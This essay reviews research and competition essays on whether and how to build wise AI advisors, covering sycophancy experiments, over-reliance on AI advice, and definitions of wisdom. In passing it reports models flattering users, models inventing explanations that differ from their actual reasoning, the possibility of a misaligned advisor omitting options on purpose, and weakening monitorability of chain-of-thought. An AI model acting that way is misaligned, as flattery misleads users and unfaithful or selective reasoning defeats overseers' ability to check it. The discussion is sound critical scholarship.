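Leong led a team on wise advisors at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on research projects, and began *Wise AI Wednesdays* partly to share the team's work. Around the same time he published *Potentially useful projects*, a list of things others could build or study. It included a "decision sanity-checker" to catch terrible decisions before they are final, and a tool that finds the main reasons two groups disagree, which he thought would be much easier than finding out who is right. He warned that some projects on the list were probably harmful on balance.

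Leong rushed to publish the list to encourage applications to the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship on AI for human reasoning, which named tools for wise decision-making as a possible topic. The fellowship offered $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects, from July to October 2025, and possible support for launching an organisation afterwards. Leong had come to think that funding for this kind of work was easier to find than he'd expected.

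He listed traditional experiments on AI wisdom as "less important". At this early stage, he preferred that people try to train or use an advisor and keep a journal, because a journal can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. That seems reasonable for finding problems, but a person who follows an advisor for three months and feels wiser cannot know how those months would have gone without it.

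### Advice that people rate highly

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column for *The New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. They found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, overstates the result, since the raters only compared the advice and nobody followed it.

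People may prefer a model's moral advice partly because of its style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier study, in which people compared moral answers by ChatGPT with answers by university undergraduates. Appiah sets a much higher standard than an undergraduate, but a polished, considerate tone could also raise a model's ratings when it is compared with him.

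The result is awkward for Leong's preferred method, imitation. Appiah is the sort of person a developer might choose to imitate, yet a perfect imitation of him would presumably get lower ratings than GPT-4o did. Either imitation would make AI advice worse, or ratings are a poor measure of wisdom.

Research on flattery supports the second explanation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When forum members had decided that the user was in the wrong, the models still took the user's side 51% of the time.

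The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that didn't flatter them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less inclined to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, and that these answers mentioned the other person less.

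This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the direct approach. A developer who trains an AI on ordinary users' ratings of wisdom will probably also teach it some flattery. Leong also hoped that people would treat imitations with more caution than they would an AI trained to be wise. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its effect on them, so a label may not be enough. But flattery did more damage when people thought the advisor was objective, which is a good reason not to advertise a product as wise.

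The study measured only what people said they would do, and part of it used a Reddit community's verdicts as the standard. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which companies have since replaced. Everyone in the live experiment talked to an AI, so the comparison can't show whether candid AI advice is better than none.

### Advice that improves decisions

People seem to act on advice from chatbots. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites Landes and colleagues, who found that people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. So users have some defence against bad advice, at least when the reasoning behind it is visibly poor.

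That defence fails when a wrong answer sounds plausible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, people without the AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% of the time for people with access to it.

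In another experiment, people without the AI gave correct answers 28% of the time. Access to it cut this to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When the researchers paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, people consulted the AI a little less and their accuracy rose to 17%, still well below the 33% accuracy of people with the same incentive and no AI. These results suggest that people are bad at noticing when AI advice fails, though they don't show that AI advice does harm on average, because the advice was wrong by design.

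People can also lose out by ignoring good advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that the AI they were working with had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised their own accuracy to only 49.8%, so they would probably have done better by copying it. When the AI explained its answer, they became more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). This is discouraging because most hopes for advisors that people can check depend on explanations, though a short explanation of a prediction is very different from a long argument about policy.

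If a wise AI advisor is supposed to teach its users some humility, admitting ignorance by occasionally declining to answer may not achieve that. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied an AI that sometimes declined to advise, and found no evidence that this changed how confident people were in their own answers before they saw any advice.

### Is there a test for wisdom?

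In a project list, Leong asks how to evaluate an AI for wisdom, and whether this is possible. So far, researchers have built tests for related qualities. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) brings together measures of rationality from several fields. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates whether AI agents show humility when information conflicts, and *Imagining and building wise machines* counts intellectual humility as part of wisdom. Tests like these can identify a model that is unfit to advise anyone, but because no people take part, they can't show that people make better decisions with a model that passes.

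Experiments with users come closer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave people advice from several AIs on 50 prediction tasks. It measured, among other things, how often people ended up right after initially disagreeing with the AI. Researchers could test Leong's panel of simulated advisors the same way, using questions whose answers will be known within weeks.

For large errors, Arel suggested estimating how bad a mistake would have been without the advice, and how likely someone was to avoid it anyway. This method fits the competition's definition of wisdom better than any of the benchmarks do, but it depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. Researchers can estimate this fairly well for a thousand small business decisions by giving the advisor to a random half of the firms, but they can't do the same for a minister who decides once.

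## Is wisdom the right quality to build into an AI?

Nobody can test an AI for wisdom, or decide whether it should have any, without some view of what wisdom is. The competition defined wisdom by its result, avoiding large errors, and didn't specify what kind of thinking produces it. Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize, thought much of wisdom was accumulated experience. Oscar Delaney thought it was intuition, and concluded that developers should avoid making AI wise for now.

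### Accumulated experience

Laine distinguished direct optimisation, which solves a problem by searching through options on the spot, from amortised optimisation, which applies the results of past data and computation. A chess player optimises directly when she works through possible moves and replies, and relies on amortised optimisation when she recognises a type of position and plays the move that usually works there. Laine thought much of wisdom is like amortised optimisation. For example, the Fuegians of South America make an arrow in 14 steps, with seven tools and six materials, and he doubted that any one person could have invented the method.

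He also explained why experience helps people avoid large errors. If a planner has ten options at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion possible plans. Nobody can search them all, so the planner needs rules of thumb about which to ignore, or has to think in bigger units, such as alliances and economies. Both depend heavily on what has happened before. This seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants wise advice about advanced AI, which has few precedents. Laine suggested using AI to run cheap simulations and war games instead.

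Experience also goes out of date, and Laine built a simple model of how much experience will matter if AI speeds up change. In the model, *I* is the effort the world currently puts into solving problems directly, and *A* is the stock of past results that are still relevant. The higher the ratio *A*/*I*, the more useful it is to rely on what people already know. If effort grows at a steady rate *g* and old results lose relevance at a rate *d*, the ratio settles at 1/(*g* + *d*). With growth of 2% a year and a loss of relevance of 3%, the stock equals 20 years of current effort. If AI raised growth to 22%, the stock would equal only four years of current effort.

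In this model, faster growth makes accumulated results less important but never irrelevant. If effort is constant and nothing goes out of date, the ratio rises for ever. (Laine says it also rises if effort grows polynomially, for example with the square of time, while old results lose relevance exponentially. That seems to be a slip, since the ratio then settles at 1/*d*.)

The reassuring conclusion depends on the kinds of growth Laine considered, none of which has a growth rate that keeps rising. If the rate did keep rising, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the ratio would fall towards zero. Laine accepted that the model is less useful just after a very fast takeoff. He also pointed out that a single country or person does only a small share of the world's problem-solving but can use most of the accumulated results. For example, a government can copy the idea of a central bank without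 working out why it needs one.

People often copy successful practices without understanding them. In Fiji, a taboo stops pregnant women from eating shark, which contains chemicals that raise the risk of birth defects, though the people who kept the taboo didn't know this. Laine worried that AI could weaken this kind of learning. If AI does most of the science, young people will have less reason to imitate great scientists. But AI systems might be much better than people at copying what works, because once one system has learned a task well, its owners can run a million copies of it. He wanted developers to make it hard for an AI to gain more copies by persuading people or seeking influence.

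Laine thought that most of the strength of 2024's language models came from amortised optimisation. GPT-4 reportedly took about 10²⁵ calculations to train, and it needed about 5 × 10¹⁴ to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Training it therefore took as much computation as producing 20 billion tokens. For comparison, he wrote that a person could say only about 300,000 words in the working time of a 16-year education.

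That figure is about a thousand times too low, since someone who speaks 150 words a minute says 300,000 words in 33 hours. At that rate, sixteen years of 2,000 hours each comes to 288 million words, so Laine probably meant 300 million. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, GPT-4's 20 billion tokens are about 50 times the human total, not 50,000 times as his published figure implies. The comparison still supports his point, but much less strongly, and it fits newer models less well because they do far more of their computation while answering.

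The judges disagreed about the essay in comments published by AI Impacts. Saad thought the distinction explained a lot of the difference between intelligence and wisdom. Nguyen found Laine's analysis easy to trust but thought it lacked a big original idea. Manley objected that following an inherited practice is only sometimes wise. One arrow-maker might follow the traditional method because he knows that generations of people have refined it and that he is unlikely to improve on it, while another copies his ancestors out of superstition. Both use amortised optimisation, so it can't be what makes the first one wise. Some practices also survive because they spread easily, as chain letters do, and benefit nobody.

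Laine had a partial answer. Manioc is a root that slowly poisons people who don't prepare it properly. A villager who skipped the tedious steps might feel well for years, and her neighbours can't explain why the steps matter. But Laine thought the neighbours had a respectable reason to keep their traditions if they had noticed that people who do so tend to do well. This comes close to meeting Manley's condition, because a good track record is a reason for trust. The villagers have that record for manioc, but a minister who consults an AI about something new would need to know whether the AI's record includes any decisions like hers.

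### Heuristics about heuristics

Suppose you are reading a novel at 1 a.m. and have to get up early. One more chapter will take fifteen minutes, which hardly matters. You make the same reasonable decision more than twenty times, and then it is 6:40. A week later, in the same position, you distrust your estimate and go to bed. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis uses examples like this to argue that wisdom consists of heuristics (rules of thumb) about other heuristics. A wise heuristic predicts what will happen if you rely on an ordinary one to decide what to do.

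Ruthenis wrote this as (Y → X) → Y, where X is a cause and Y is an effect. A planner reasons backwards from the effect she wants to an action that would cause it, which is Y → X. Wisdom is the ability to predict the real effect of that reasoning. In the example, you want both a chapter and a good night's sleep, so you decide to read for another fifteen minutes. A wise person would predict an exhausted morning. Ruthenis admitted that his formula seemed less convincing for beliefs than for plans.

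He defined philosophical reasoning as deriving new ontologies, and hoped that a formal definition would let more people work on it and eventually help to automate it. A good ontology divides a subject into parts that people can study separately. His model borrows from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. It starts with detailed facts L₁, L₂ and so on, and looks for a summary H that makes them roughly independent of one another:

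P(Lᵢ | all the other Ls, H) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

For example, suppose you measure small patches of a spinning gear. At first, you can infer a lot about the other patches from the speed of one. Once you know how fast the whole gear rotates, measuring one patch's speed adds almost nothing to what you know about the others. A good summary of the gear therefore includes its rotation speed, along with things like its material, and an engineer can study each patch's remaining quirks separately. Ruthenis thought that finding H is philosophy, even when physicists do it, and that applying a known H is ordinary research or engineering.

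Manley was unsure how the model would handle a concept such as "tree", which covers many incompatible detailed descriptions. A tree can have exactly 10,000 leaves or exactly 10,001, but not both, so these two descriptions aren't independent even when we know that it is a tree. The judges were mostly commenting on earlier drafts, and the published essay seems to avoid the problem because each L describes a different tree, and the number of leaves on one tree doesn't rule out any number on another.

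Their broader criticisms still apply. Manley thought Ruthenis had described one thing that philosophers do and one thing that wise people do, both worth studying, but hadn't defined philosophy or wisdom. Saad felt the essay was bold at the expense of caution, and that it theorised about philosophy without showing much knowledge of the discipline. Nguyen said Ruthenis made many claims without arguing for them. All three also liked much of the essay. Manley thought its account of wisdom improved on Laine's because it helps explain why some accumulated habits aren't wise, and why people can sometimes work out a wise rule without long experience.

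If Ruthenis is right, developers may not need to build wisdom in. He expected any AI with general intelligence to acquire it, because checking your own reasoning helps with almost any goal. This is a stronger version of the objection that wise advisors would arrive by default. (He also thought that language models couldn't derive new ontologies, but he was describing the models of 2024.)

Ruthenis didn't find the prospect reassuring, because an AI told to make as much money as possible by any means might carry out the order wisely without asking whether a wiser owner would have given it. He wanted AI that would refuse such orders, but saw that its designers would need some philosophical competence to understand why they should build it that way. This suggests that the important quality in an advisor is a willingness to question what the user wants, which better planning skills wouldn't provide.

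### Intuition

In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, Delaney complained that the competition's definition of wisdom made him think of generals and logistics experts, and that it was too close to plain good thinking. He proposed defining wisdom as the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics.

1. Wisdom is mainly a matter of intuition, built up through long experience.
2. Someone can easily report an intuition but can't easily explain where it came from. The reasons people give afterwards are often not the real ones.
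3. Other people therefore have to take a wise judgement on trust.
4. People shouldn't take the judgements of early artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans at most tasks) on trust, because it may be mistaken or misaligned.
5. Developers should therefore prefer AI that reasons carefully and reports its reasoning truthfully, and people should keep relying on their own moral intuitions.

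Delaney illustrated the first two premises with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network, trained on a vast number of games, suggests strong moves almost instantly. Its tree search explores how the game might continue after each move. Delaney compared wisdom to the policy network, which produces ratings for moves but no explanation of them, and careful reasoning to the tree search.

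AlphaGo is also a problem for his conclusion. As he acknowledged, Go has so many possible games that the search would be hopeless without the policy network to narrow them down. A careful reasoner also needs intuition to decide which options are worth examining. An AI could write an impeccable comparison of three plans for an emergency call system but omit a fourth, better plan, and a reader could check every line without learning why it was missing.

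Delaney contrasted a "Peter Singer AI" with a "Dalai Lama AI". Singer is a philosopher known for following widely shared moral intuitions to demanding conclusions, and an AI like him would set out each step of its reasoning for people to check. An AI like the Dalai Lama would be full of insights, but nobody could easily verify how it reached them. Delaney preferred the Singer AI, at least until people are very confident that they can trust AI. After that, he thought they might want to hand over important decisions to an AI that doesn't have to explain itself.

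Delaney's argument depends largely on how wisdom is defined. In the competition's sense, the Singer AI could be very wise, so Delaney has given a reason to avoid unexplained advice rather than wisdom itself. That is still a useful warning, since Laine also listed being hard to verify among the marks of wisdom, and Manley recommended reading Delaney's essay as a counterweight to Laine's. Nguyen liked the challenge to the competition's premise but wanted Delaney to ask what had made wisdom attractive to the organisers, and whether AI could have that quality without the drawback. Leong commented that his position was "the exact opposite" and linked to his notes on wisdom explosions and wise advisors. Those notes mostly argue that wisdom is valuable, which Delaney needn't deny.

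### Managing one's own thinking

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (preprint 2024, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026), the psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann, with Amir-Hossein Karimi, Yoshua Bengio and other colleagues, describe wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which calculation can't solve. A problem may be intractable because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the situation is unlike anything in past experience, or because it involves values that have no common scale, such as money and a sister's affection.

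Some of these strategies are object-level, meaning that they deal with the problem itself. They include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as a risk score. These strategies often conflict or need information that the person doesn't have, so people also need metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer their own thinking. Metacognition helps them look for missing information, choose between conflicting strategies, and reject an answer that makes no sense.

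One of the paper's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a puzzling patient. She could trust her own judgement or defer to someone who knows more. She recognises that she doesn't understand the symptoms, and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. She considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes the colleague's view less relevant, and then adopts it. Metacognition helps her choose between the options her medical knowledge gives her.

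Johnson and colleagues think that AI is weakest at this kind of metacognition, and that improving it would bring four benefits.

- **Robustness.** An AI that monitors its own strategies would give more consistent answers, look for gaps in its data, and be less confident in unfamiliar situations.
- **Explainability.** People need metacognition to justify their decisions, so an AI with more of it could probably explain itself better.
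- **Cooperation.** The AI would be better at judging what its partners know, whom to believe, and which promises are credible.
- **Safety.** It would anticipate more of its own failures. It might also handle conflicts between human values better than an AI trained to follow one fixed set, for example by tending not to act when an action might cause serious harm by somebody's standards.

The first benefit is the most convincing, because many AI mistakes come from confident guessing. The argument about safety relies more on an analogy with people. The paper reports that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, and suggests that wise AI might too. A possible reason it gives is that cooperation benefits people who will meet again or have a reputation to protect. A very powerful AI might not need partners or a good reputation, and then the same metacognition could make it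 better at pursuing selfish goals.

This account challenges Delaney's second premise, because much of Daphne's wisdom is easy to put into words. She could tell the patient, "I don't recognise this pattern, so I asked the doctor who has treated you for years." The paper suggests training AI to describe its metacognition in the same way. Developers could also reward a model only when both its strategy and its answer are good, so that it gets no credit for a lucky guess.

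But Johnson and colleagues also cite evidence that models make up explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. Some psychologists think people do this too, and that introspection is mostly storytelling after the event. If those psychologists are right, Johnson and colleagues write, the most anyone can hope for is a more useful story. This is very close to Delaney's worry about reasons people invent afterwards.

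A made-up explanation can still contain claims that people can check. If an advisor says that a trial included no rural call centres, an official can look at the list of centres, whether or not that fact influenced the advice. But the official can't check whether the advisor left something out on purpose. So the account is a fairly good answer to Delaney when the danger is an honest mistake, but a much weaker one when the advisor may be misaligned.

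### Can people rely on reasoning they can read?

Delaney's alternative has the same weakness. It requires AI that truthfully reports its reasoning. A commenter on his essay equated this with faithful chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

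This makes his warning more important and his remedy less certain. Developers can't assume that a model which reasons carefully will remain easy to inspect, so they would have to keep it inspectable deliberately, perhaps by giving up some performance. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. If developers fail to preserve that ability, an AI whose written reasoning resembles Peter Singer's may be as hard to verify as one that resembles the Dalai Lama.

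### Moral judgement

Delaney wanted to leave moral judgements to people, but Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, thought a good general AI would have to make its own. A system that approves parole makes morally important decisions, and a system that maximises total happiness follows a moral theory. In Sparks's sense, neither makes a moral judgement unless it has what he called reflective distance, the ability to step back from its aim and ask, "Yes, but would it be good?"

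Such judgements are philosophically strange. They resemble beliefs, because people try to get them right, and desires, because they move people to act. Their subject matter is also odd. An action may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" doesn't just mean "keeps a promise", since it is sometimes right to break one.

Sparks's main target was a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to satisfy human preferences, to start out uncertain what those preferences are, and to learn them by watching what people do. This avoids giving a machine a fixed goal that turns out badly, as King Midas's wish did. But people can prefer terrible things. Societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or sex, and Sparks thinks most people today prefer to treat animals horrifically. Even a machine that was certain of human preferences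 should be able to consider whether satisfying them is right.

He was much less sure how to build one. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward, and an agent with a fixed reward can't question it. Sparks considered agents that always stay uncertain about their reward, but he didn't know what kind of uncertainty would be enough. Nguyen strongly disagreed with this part of the essay and doubted that uncertainty has much to do with moral reflection. She seems to be right, since an employee can be unsure what her boss wants without ever wondering whether it is good. Still, Sparks saw no reason to think the task is impossible.

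The question has since become more practical, because Anthropic wants Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". The Prindle Institute asked whether Claude can exercise moral judgement. An advisor may not need moral judgement in Sparks's full sense, because it can raise a moral question and let a person answer it, though it would still have to recognise which questions are worth raising. An agent that acts alone has to answer the question itself, so Sparks's argument applies to it much more strongly.

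In his closing remarks for AI Impacts, Manley wondered whether wisdom was the right concept to focus on, and said that alignment was the most pressing problem for AI to help with. He guessed that systems designed to support human reasoning could be quite useful for alignment, but was less optimistic that making AI wise, or good at philosophy, would help. He made one exception for systems trained to reason carefully and legibly about human values, which might eventually help people design AI that reflects those values.

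Manley's preference seems sensible while people can still follow the reasoning, because a researcher who understands an argument can reject it. But his exception is close to what many people would call a wise advisor, and it also depends on people still being able to follow the AI's reasoning.
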